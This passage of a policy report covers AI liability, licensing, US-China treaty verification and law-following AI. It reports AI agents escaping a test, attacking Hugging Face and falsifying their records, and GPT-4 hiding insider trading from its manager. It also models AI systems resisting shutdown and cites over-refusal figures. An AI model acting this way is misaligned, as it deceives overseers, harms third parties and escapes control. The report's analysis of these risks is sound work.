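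None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Congress tends to move slowly on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Like Sanders and Casar's bill, the three will probably lapse in early January. The sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could still veto them.

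### Liability after harm

Lawmakers can also leave safety decisions to developers and make them pay when their systems cause harm. Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test and destroys a hospital's records, costing the hospital $40 million. Under negligence law, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

American courts sometimes apply a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution they omitted would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If better isolation would have cost $1 million and cut the chance of the $40 million accident from 10% to 2%, it would have prevented an expected loss of $3.2 million (8% of $40 million), so leaving it out was negligent.

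Under strict liability, the hospital only has to show that the agent caused the damage. The developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. It still has a reason to buy the better isolation, and also to run fewer dangerous tests. A court deciding on negligence would rarely consider how many of those tests the developer ran.

Strict liability suits frontier AI fairly well because nobody knows what reasonable care in alignment looks like. A judge might assess a developer's care by what other developers do, and they may all be careless. Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems. But strict liability could be unfair if it made developers pay for whatever their customers did. A company that sells a general tool can't foresee every use of it, and a developer might withdraw its chatbot if it had to pay for every fraud committed with it.

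SAFE would sensibly hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI would probably be liable to Hugging Face under this rule, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and could not have prevented it. Liability is also returning to American AI bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill.

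Existing criminal law might apply to some of these cases too. LawAI sees a reasonable argument for applying the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, when a company's AI agents break into someone else's computers. But the courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no person meant to attack anyone. LawAI wants Congress to make the law cover developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

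### Proving the cause

Under either rule, the victim must connect the harm to the developer. This is easy when the developer keeps the agent's records and admits what happened, as OpenAI did. It is much harder if a criminal attacks a hospital with software that an AI model helped to write. The victim may not know which model was used, and the criminal could have downloaded its weights and run it on his own computer, leaving the developer with no records.

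A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If three developers' models were equally likely to have written the software, the probability for each is 33%, and the hospital loses against all of them. Courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug and recover damages from each in proportion to its market share, although she couldn't identify which one had made the pills her mother took.

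A victim who sues the right developer for negligence must still show that better precautions would have prevented the harm. That may require expert analysis of a model that only the defendant can inspect, and agents sometimes falsify their own records, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December, partly addresses this. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. But it covers only harm to individuals, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face.

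### Harm larger than the company

A developer can't pay more in damages than it has, and nobody could sue it after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society $20 billion on average, four times its cost. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so it would save only $1 billion on average, and it would skip the precaution if it cared only about money.

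Compulsory insurance helps with moderate-sized accidents, since an insurer would want to inspect the company before covering it. But insurers have limited money and would refuse to cover the worst cases. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, but the law caps what they owe beyond that, so the public still bears the largest risks.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for catastrophes that almost happened. Suppose an AI accident did $10 million of damage, and a court found that it had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $20 trillion catastrophe. The court could add $2 billion in punitive damages, which the company could afford. This would give developers a much better incentive to prevent catastrophes, but the court would have to estimate the probability from very little evidence. Liability is therefore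 useful for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, but for the largest risks a government needs some power to stop a company beforehand.

### What limits the regulators

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a federal testing rule would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to delay safe models or approve models it hadn't properly tested. Under SAFE, it would also have to set standards for alignment, which no one yet knows how to measure well.

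Officials can also misuse discretion. In March the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As LawAI recounts, one federal judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. An appeals court upheld the exclusion under a different law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A government in a dispute with a developer over weapons could delay the developer's licence and claim that safety was the reason. Published criteria, written reasons and quick appeals would reduce that danger.

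The First Amendment may also protect companies from duties to publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could object to a compulsory safety framework on similar grounds. The state would have a better case than California did, because safety test results are mostly facts about a product, whereas deciding what counts as hate speech involves political opinion. A duty to report confidentially to a regulator might be even easier to defend in court, but the public would learn less.

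Federal and state rules can also conflict. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have required safety plans and audits nationwide but blocked some state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the act might override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance.

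Companies reply that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. That is a fair objection to 50 different definitions of an incident, but a weaker one to 50 similar safety plans, because a developer can write one plan that satisfies the strictest state. The argument has also lost support in Congress. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

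### Whether licences protect large companies

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, so licensing hurts small companies more. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 40% of the budget of a rival that spends $50 million. Critics suspect that this is why some large developers have asked for regulation.

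Lawmakers can mostly avoid this by exempting small companies. The July version of FRONTIER covered only developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and put those that, together with their affiliates, had spent more on AI over the previous three years in higher tiers (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Companies with enough money to train such a model can usually pay for the tests.

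Exemptions work less well for a company just below the leaders, which will face the full cost as soon as it starts to catch up. Like compute thresholds, they can also miss small developers whose efficient models become dangerous. The government could pay for the tests, which would remove most of the cost advantage for large companies and stop them from choosing their own auditors. Companies would still have to wait for approval, and a delay of several months would hurt a challenger with one product more than a company with twenty.

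## Agreements between countries and how they could be checked

A national law binds only the companies and computers a government can reach. If the United States capped training runs, a developer might move its next run to a country without a cap. A model's weights can cross a border in minutes if a company publishes them or a spy steals them. Each government also fears that its rival will carry on if it pauses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a deal between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

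China is much further behind the United States in hardware than in AI models. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than the countries' total capacity. Despite the shortage, Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. The hardware gap is a reason to think that the United States could slow down a little without losing its lead. It also makes a deal harder, because under an equal cap on training the country with more chips would give up a bigger advantage.

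### Stopping or racing

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to stop developing more powerful AI or to race. The table shows the value of each outcome from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), first for the United States and then for China. The numbers are invented, but they reflect a common view that winning alone is best and that stopping together is better than racing together.

| United States | China | Winner keeps control of its AI | Winner has a 60% chance of losing control |
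|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Races | Stops | 10, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Stops | Races | 0, 10 | 0, 4 |
| Races | Races | 3, 3 | 1.2, 1.2 |

If the winner keeps control, the United States does better by racing, whether China holds back (a payoff of 10 instead of 6) or races too (3 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 3, although both would get 6 if neither raced.

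The last column assumes that losing control leaves both countries with 0. If China stops, the United States now does better by stopping too (6 instead of 4). But if China races, the United States should still race (1.2 instead of 0). Both countries stopping and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how much each country trusts the other to stop. With these numbers, the United States should stop if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that China will. If winning certainly meant losing control, neither side would gain by racing. A government that considers loss of control worse than defeat by a rival would stop at a lower level of danger than the table implies.

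Detection can also deter cheating. Suppose both countries agree to stop, each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating, and the winner of a race would keep control of its AI. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is d, cheating is worth 10(1 − d) + 3d on average. That is less than the 6 from keeping the agreement once d exceeds 57%. If the winner had a 20% chance of losing control, a detection rate of 36% would be enough. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every cheat, and they can miss more if both governments fear losing control of what they build.

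*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which one country might advance in secret. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less time to reach the level at which AI development was paused, leaving less time to respond. In Gan's simulations, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last until about month 32. A pause that depends on monitoring alone may therefore be too short for the decades of alignment research that some of its supporters want.

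### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have written the most detailed treaty text so far. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector would have to apply that definition, because the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build such a system. This avoids the main drafting problem of the national bans. Article IV turns MIRI's proposed thresholds into rules:

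| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |

A developer that wants approval must submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

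**Chips.** Under Article V, each country has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners can keep their chips but must house them where inspectors can reach them and get permission before moving them. Article VI requires new chips to be monitored from the factory onwards and bars sales to countries outside the treaty by default, which gives those countries a reason to join. If inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to turn them off.

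Articles VIII and IX restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they expect that without a ban, algorithms will improve until even home computers become dangerous. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is more practical than it sounds, because the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. It would be much less practical if AI systems did the research, because officials could not interview every copy of a model.

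Under Article X, a suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. A serious flaw is that each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its spies and satellites, but it could not carry out the inspection meant to settle its suspicions.

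Article XI gives a country accused of a breach five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII lets members sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the others promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres. A country can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but Article XV requires it to give up or disable its large clusters first, and the deterrent against leaving without doing so is again the threat of force.

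Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their proposed treaty. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

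The draft treaty mainly controls training, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could do little to help create superintelligence. That assumption has since become weaker, because METR has found that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues expect that this would need more invasive measures and might even be impossible to check.

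### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so they need heavy transmission lines and a great deal of cooling, both of which satellites can see. A thousand draw less than one megawatt, which is unremarkable for a factory. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Monitoring electricity use |
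|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful |

A country could therefore break the treaty's limit in under two weeks with a cluster that satellites might easily miss. Matching the largest training runs would be much harder. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while 100,000 would need about four months. Satellites protect well against a secret project at today's frontier but poorly against one that relies on better algorithms. That weakness is the strongest argument for the treaty's unpopular restrictions on research.

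Satellite images also can't show what a building is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that they probably won't distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Infrared images help, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day, but someone usually still has to go inside to check.

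Sales records work for clusters of any size because so few companies make and sell the chips, but they can't be used to find chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for that four-month run if a government could gather them in one place, though a site that size would be visible. Records from Nvidia and TSMC also reveal little about Huawei's growing production.

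### What needs inspectors, and what could stay hidden

Inside a registered data centre, inspectors have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. With 2025 methods, slow cables between the chips would make large training runs impractical but still let people use existing models. Inspectors could also ask for a log of everything the chips did and rerun a random sample of entries to see whether the results match.

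An inspector needs to know that a log of the data entering and leaving a cluster is complete, but neither side will trust a recording device that the other built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all of this data without a processor that both sides trust. The method would provide raw evidence for other checks, but only at sites that inspectors already know about.

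Chips that meter or limit their own use could replace many visits by inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on such chips and on cryptographic proofs of compliance, neither of which is yet reliable enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. They propose using inspectors or turning the chips off until then.

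Undeclared sites are the hardest problem. A government might put a data centre underground, in an ordinary factory or even under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal an underwater site, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated the question. It is also unclear whether a country could train a frontier model underwater. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, but argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a project split between small clusters.

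Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each of 1,000 people had an independent 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. With 50 people, the chance would be 5%. A small team's search for better algorithms would be the hardest breach to detect, since it might need few chips until it succeeded. Publishing research on detection can also help people evade it, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

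### Lessons from earlier agreements

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is part of the reason there are so few, along with American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making bomb material. The treaty offered members help with civilian nuclear power. It failed mostly with countries that never joined (India, Pakistan and Israel) or that left (North Korea). Iraq, a member, ran a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

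AI chips are scarce, like the material for nuclear bombs, but a model's weights are easy to copy, unlike plutonium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, while an AI treaty would have to restrain the countries leading in AI.

Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union restrained leaders. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections, including permanent monitoring at factory gates, and both sides destroyed the missiles it banned. It worked partly because missiles are large and inspectors can count them. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, so even a treaty with good inspections may last only as long as both sides want it.

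**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers, who are much less likely to speak in a police state. The convention is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research, because a laboratory working on a vaccine can look very like one working on a weapon. A ban on AI research would be easier to check, as long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips.

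The 1997 **Chemical Weapons Convention** has a better record. It lets inspectors into military sites and private factories, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Armies gave up little, because chemical weapons are of limited use against soldiers with protective equipment. Syria nevertheless used them after joining, and no member has requested a surprise inspection of another. An AI treaty would require governments to give up something they consider far more valuable, so it would need stronger inspections and governments willing to use them.

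No binding worldwide treaty bans human cloning, though many countries prohibit it and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Yet there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human. The procedure is dangerous, most people find it repugnant, and a country that allowed it would gain almost nothing. Scientists and governments can thus leave a technology alone, but this is only weak evidence that they would do so with one that promises enormous profits and military power. Leaders might show the same restraint with AI if they came to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves, as in the last column of the payoff table.

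### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

States might restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

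This kind of sabotage has precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran, unlike China or the United States, couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticise the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes developing its AI, and a country that expects sabotage can spread its chips over many sites or bury them. Bombing a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

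Jason Ross Arnold makes a different objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government can't threaten a project at the right moment if it doesn't know how advanced the project is. It might miss a breakthrough, or start a war over an ordinary data centre. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, treats fully automated AI research as the development that states most need to deter. That threshold is sensible but hard to monitor from abroad. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

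Deterrence may still give governments a reason to negotiate. If each side fears sabotage, both might prefer inspections to guessing what the other is building. But the threat of sabotage works best against large, visible projects, so on its own it could push governments towards smaller, secret ones that are harder to check.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Published accounts of the two summits contain no limit on training, no register of chips and no inspections. The commitments and claims differ a great deal in how firm they are:

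| Subject | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Written American account of an agreement |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Written American account of an agreement to set one up |
| Keeping AI under human control | Chinese account, November | Written record of Xi's own remarks |
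| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | News report, November | No published terms |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November | Said in a television interview |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which promised another exchange by November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement on guardrails and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes binding limits unlikely for now. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

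The military understanding is the least certain result, though it sounds like the most important. Bessent told CNBC the day after the summit that both leaders agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention this and records only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a written version would cover only the use of AI in war, so companies would remain free to build superhuman systems.

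The two governments are also still competing over chips. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Scher and colleagues imagine six stages on the way to a safe superintelligence, starting with joint declarations and better communication, with negotiated limits only in the third. The incident channel belongs to the early stages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972. If superhuman AI is only a few years away, American and Chinese negotiators will have to move much faster. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

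## Whether law could bind the AI systems themselves

The laws and treaties discussed so far bind people, companies and governments. AI agents have no legal duties, so if one breaks into a hospital's network, a court has to look for a responsible person or company. It may not find one if no person intended the break-in. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised acts in the recent OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to a particular company or developer. Some legal scholars therefore want rules for the agents' own conduct as well as for developers.

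### Why people obey the law, and whether software would

People obey the law partly because they fear punishment. A court could punish an agent by switching it off, seizing its assets, retraining it or deleting it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that this would work, because companies have little reason to build agents that courts can easily disable, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and the threat may not deter the agent. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to help others, so a threat to switch them off might have done very little to deter them.

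Copying makes punishment even harder. Prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses, but if a court deletes one copy of an agent, another copy with the same weights can carry on in a different country. The court would have to reach every copy, which is feasible if one company holds the weights but hopeless if anyone can download them.

People also obey out of habit, or because they think they should. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that people who accept rules as standards for their own conduct take the "internal point of view". An AI system would have to acquire any similar habit or attitude through training. Copying is then an advantage, because every copy inherits the results of that training, and a developer can test an agent thousands of times before releasing it. But anyone who has the model's weights can also remove the habit or attitude with further training.

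Finally, other people can obstruct lawbreakers, as when a bank blocks a suspicious payment. This could work on any software, whatever its aims. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an ID showing it has passed lawfulness tests. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had talked them into.

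### An agent that refuses an illegal shortcut

Suppose a building firm tells its agent to win a city contract for school repairs, which would bring a profit of $1 million. The agent finds a leaked password that would let it read rival firms' sealed bids. Using the password would raise the chance of winning from 25% to 95%, adding $700,000 to the firm's expected profit. If the city has a 5% chance of finding out, an agent that weighs only the firm's costs and benefits will use the password unless the penalty is more than $14 million.

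O'Keefe and colleagues call this kind of agent an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it wouldn't benefit that user. They want the law to require that agents, at least where the stakes are high, refuse illegal acts even when their users order them. A law-following agent would leave the password alone and submit an honest bid.

One proposal is to make an AI agent a "legal actor", which has legal duties but no rights of its own. The combination is unusual, but its proponents argue that anything able to read a law and adjust its behaviour can reasonably have a duty to do so. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares the idea with Spanish entities that lack legal personality, such as an unsettled estate, which tax law can treat as a taxpayer. The comparison shows that the law can impose duties on something without legal personality,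 although an estate has people to file its tax returns.

The proposal matters most for governments. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, an AI prison warden fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay. But an AI warden isn't a "person" under that law, the medical staff didn't know the note was fake, and some states are almost immune from being sued, so the prisoner might get nothing. Legislators could fix this by letting victims sue the government directly. Because compensation wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight, O'Keefe and colleagues would also keep AI agents out of such jobs until tests show that they follow the law.

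Another worry is that AI could help a dictator take power. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. A government staffed by AI agents that obey any order would lose that protection. Agents that follow the law would restore it, but only until the dictator managed to change the law.

### Vague laws and unreliable training

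Many laws rely on words such as "reasonable", and lawyers often disagree about what those laws require. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance that it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. The agent would still need to know how much legal risk it may take. If it refused whenever it saw any risk, it would be nearly useless. If it accepted a 5% risk on each of 1,000 decisions, it would break the law about 50 times.

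Copies of one agent would tend to misread a law in the same way, and a single judge's ruling could change how millions of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

A more basic difficulty is that developers can't yet train agents to obey any set of rules reliably, which is the alignment problem again. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and don't expect agents to follow the law by default. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post by O'Keefe, argued that a system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among ones that ignore it in pursuit of their goals. The commenter may be right about a system that serves humanity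 as a whole, but most agents serve a particular customer, who may want the agent to break the law, for example to see rivals' bids.

### Whether current models follow the law

Models can already read statutes and reason about them, but knowing the law doesn't ensure that they obey it. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at an invented company. It often traded illegally on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now very old, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also did things that would probably be crimes if a person did them.

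Kolt describes newer tests at his Hebrew University laboratory that measure whether agents trade on inside information, produce deceptive marketing or use copyrighted material without permission. He reports that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law improves its behaviour in some cases, but he gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A superhuman agent might avoid obvious violations while committing ones that people can't detect. Kolt suggests using other AI systems to check for these, which helps only if those systems are reliable.

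Companies' written rules differ on whether their models must obey the law. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to take illegal actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Hugging Face attack, though it was running without many of its usual protections. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a short list of absolute limits, and Kolt points out that obeying the law isn't one of them. Amodei has said that every model could in principle be required to have a constitution that begins with a "special section that takes precedence", and Kolt thinks the law could be that section.

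Strict rules may also make agents refuse too much. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, which refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests but complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. These tests measured compliance with OpenAI's content rules, not the law, but a law-following agent would face the same trade-off.

### When AI systems use, write and enforce the law

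The bidding agent is what Kolt calls a "subject of law", since its actions either comply with the law or break it. It would also be a "consumer of law" if it negotiated the contract or helped the firm sue the city for not paying. Other agents would be producers of law if they had drafted the city's bidding rules, and enforcers if they checked the bids.

AI is already being used to write laws and other rules. In 2023 a Brazilian city used ChatGPT to write a law about water meters, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for national legislation. Several Claude models helped to write the constitution that governs Claude.

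If AI helps to write and enforce the rules for AI, it may be able to weaken them. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations because they make its own transactions easier. Agents could weaken rules even without conspiring. If agents running on the same model drafted a city's bidding rules, prepared the bids and checked them, they might all overlook the same loophole. The city could reduce this danger by using a different model for each job.

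A superhuman agent could also do great harm without breaking any law. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find loopholes, including some that humans couldn't understand. Courts can counter loopholes, as when American judges disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to avoid tax. But someone must notice a loophole first, and an agent could find new ones much faster than courts close them.

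Kolt hopes that agents with something like Hart's internal point of view would respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. He calls the effort to build agents that follow legal rules and principles "legal alignment". He accepts that nobody knows whether researchers can give agents this point of view. Agents that had it would also have more discretion, because they would have to decide what a law was for.

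Very effective enforcement can also be harmful. AI could detect and punish every minor offence, which would make civil disobedience nearly impossible. An authoritarian government could use agents that followed its laws perfectly to enforce them against every dissident, so requiring AI to follow the law is a good restraint only if the law itself is good.

### Making peace pay better than conflict

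The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would rely less on obedience. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers AI systems that are about as capable as people, can plan strategically and have goals their makers didn't intend. Owners will want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system has a reason to resist, so each side has a reason to strike first.

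The table illustrates this with invented numbers. People "attack" by shutting the system down permanently, and the AI attacks by disabling or destroying human power. In each pair, the first number is the value to people and the second is the value to the AI.

| People | AI | Without trade | With trade worth 5 to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 8, 8 |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
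| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | Attacks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side in the game does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down doesn't help here either, because both sides would prefer peace only if each got a payoff of more than 4, or more than 8 in total, and peace without trade produces only 6. Salib and Goldstein find that such a right can work in some versions of the game, but people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

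Because trade leaves people and AI systems with more in total, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, though not vote. People might, for example, give a system computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. Courts could not enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce small deals, and the prospect of many more deals gives each side a reason not to attack the other.

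In the last column, each side does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. But if it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking (1 instead of 0). With these numbers, a side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do so. If trade were worth only 2 to each side, the threshold would rise to 50%. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

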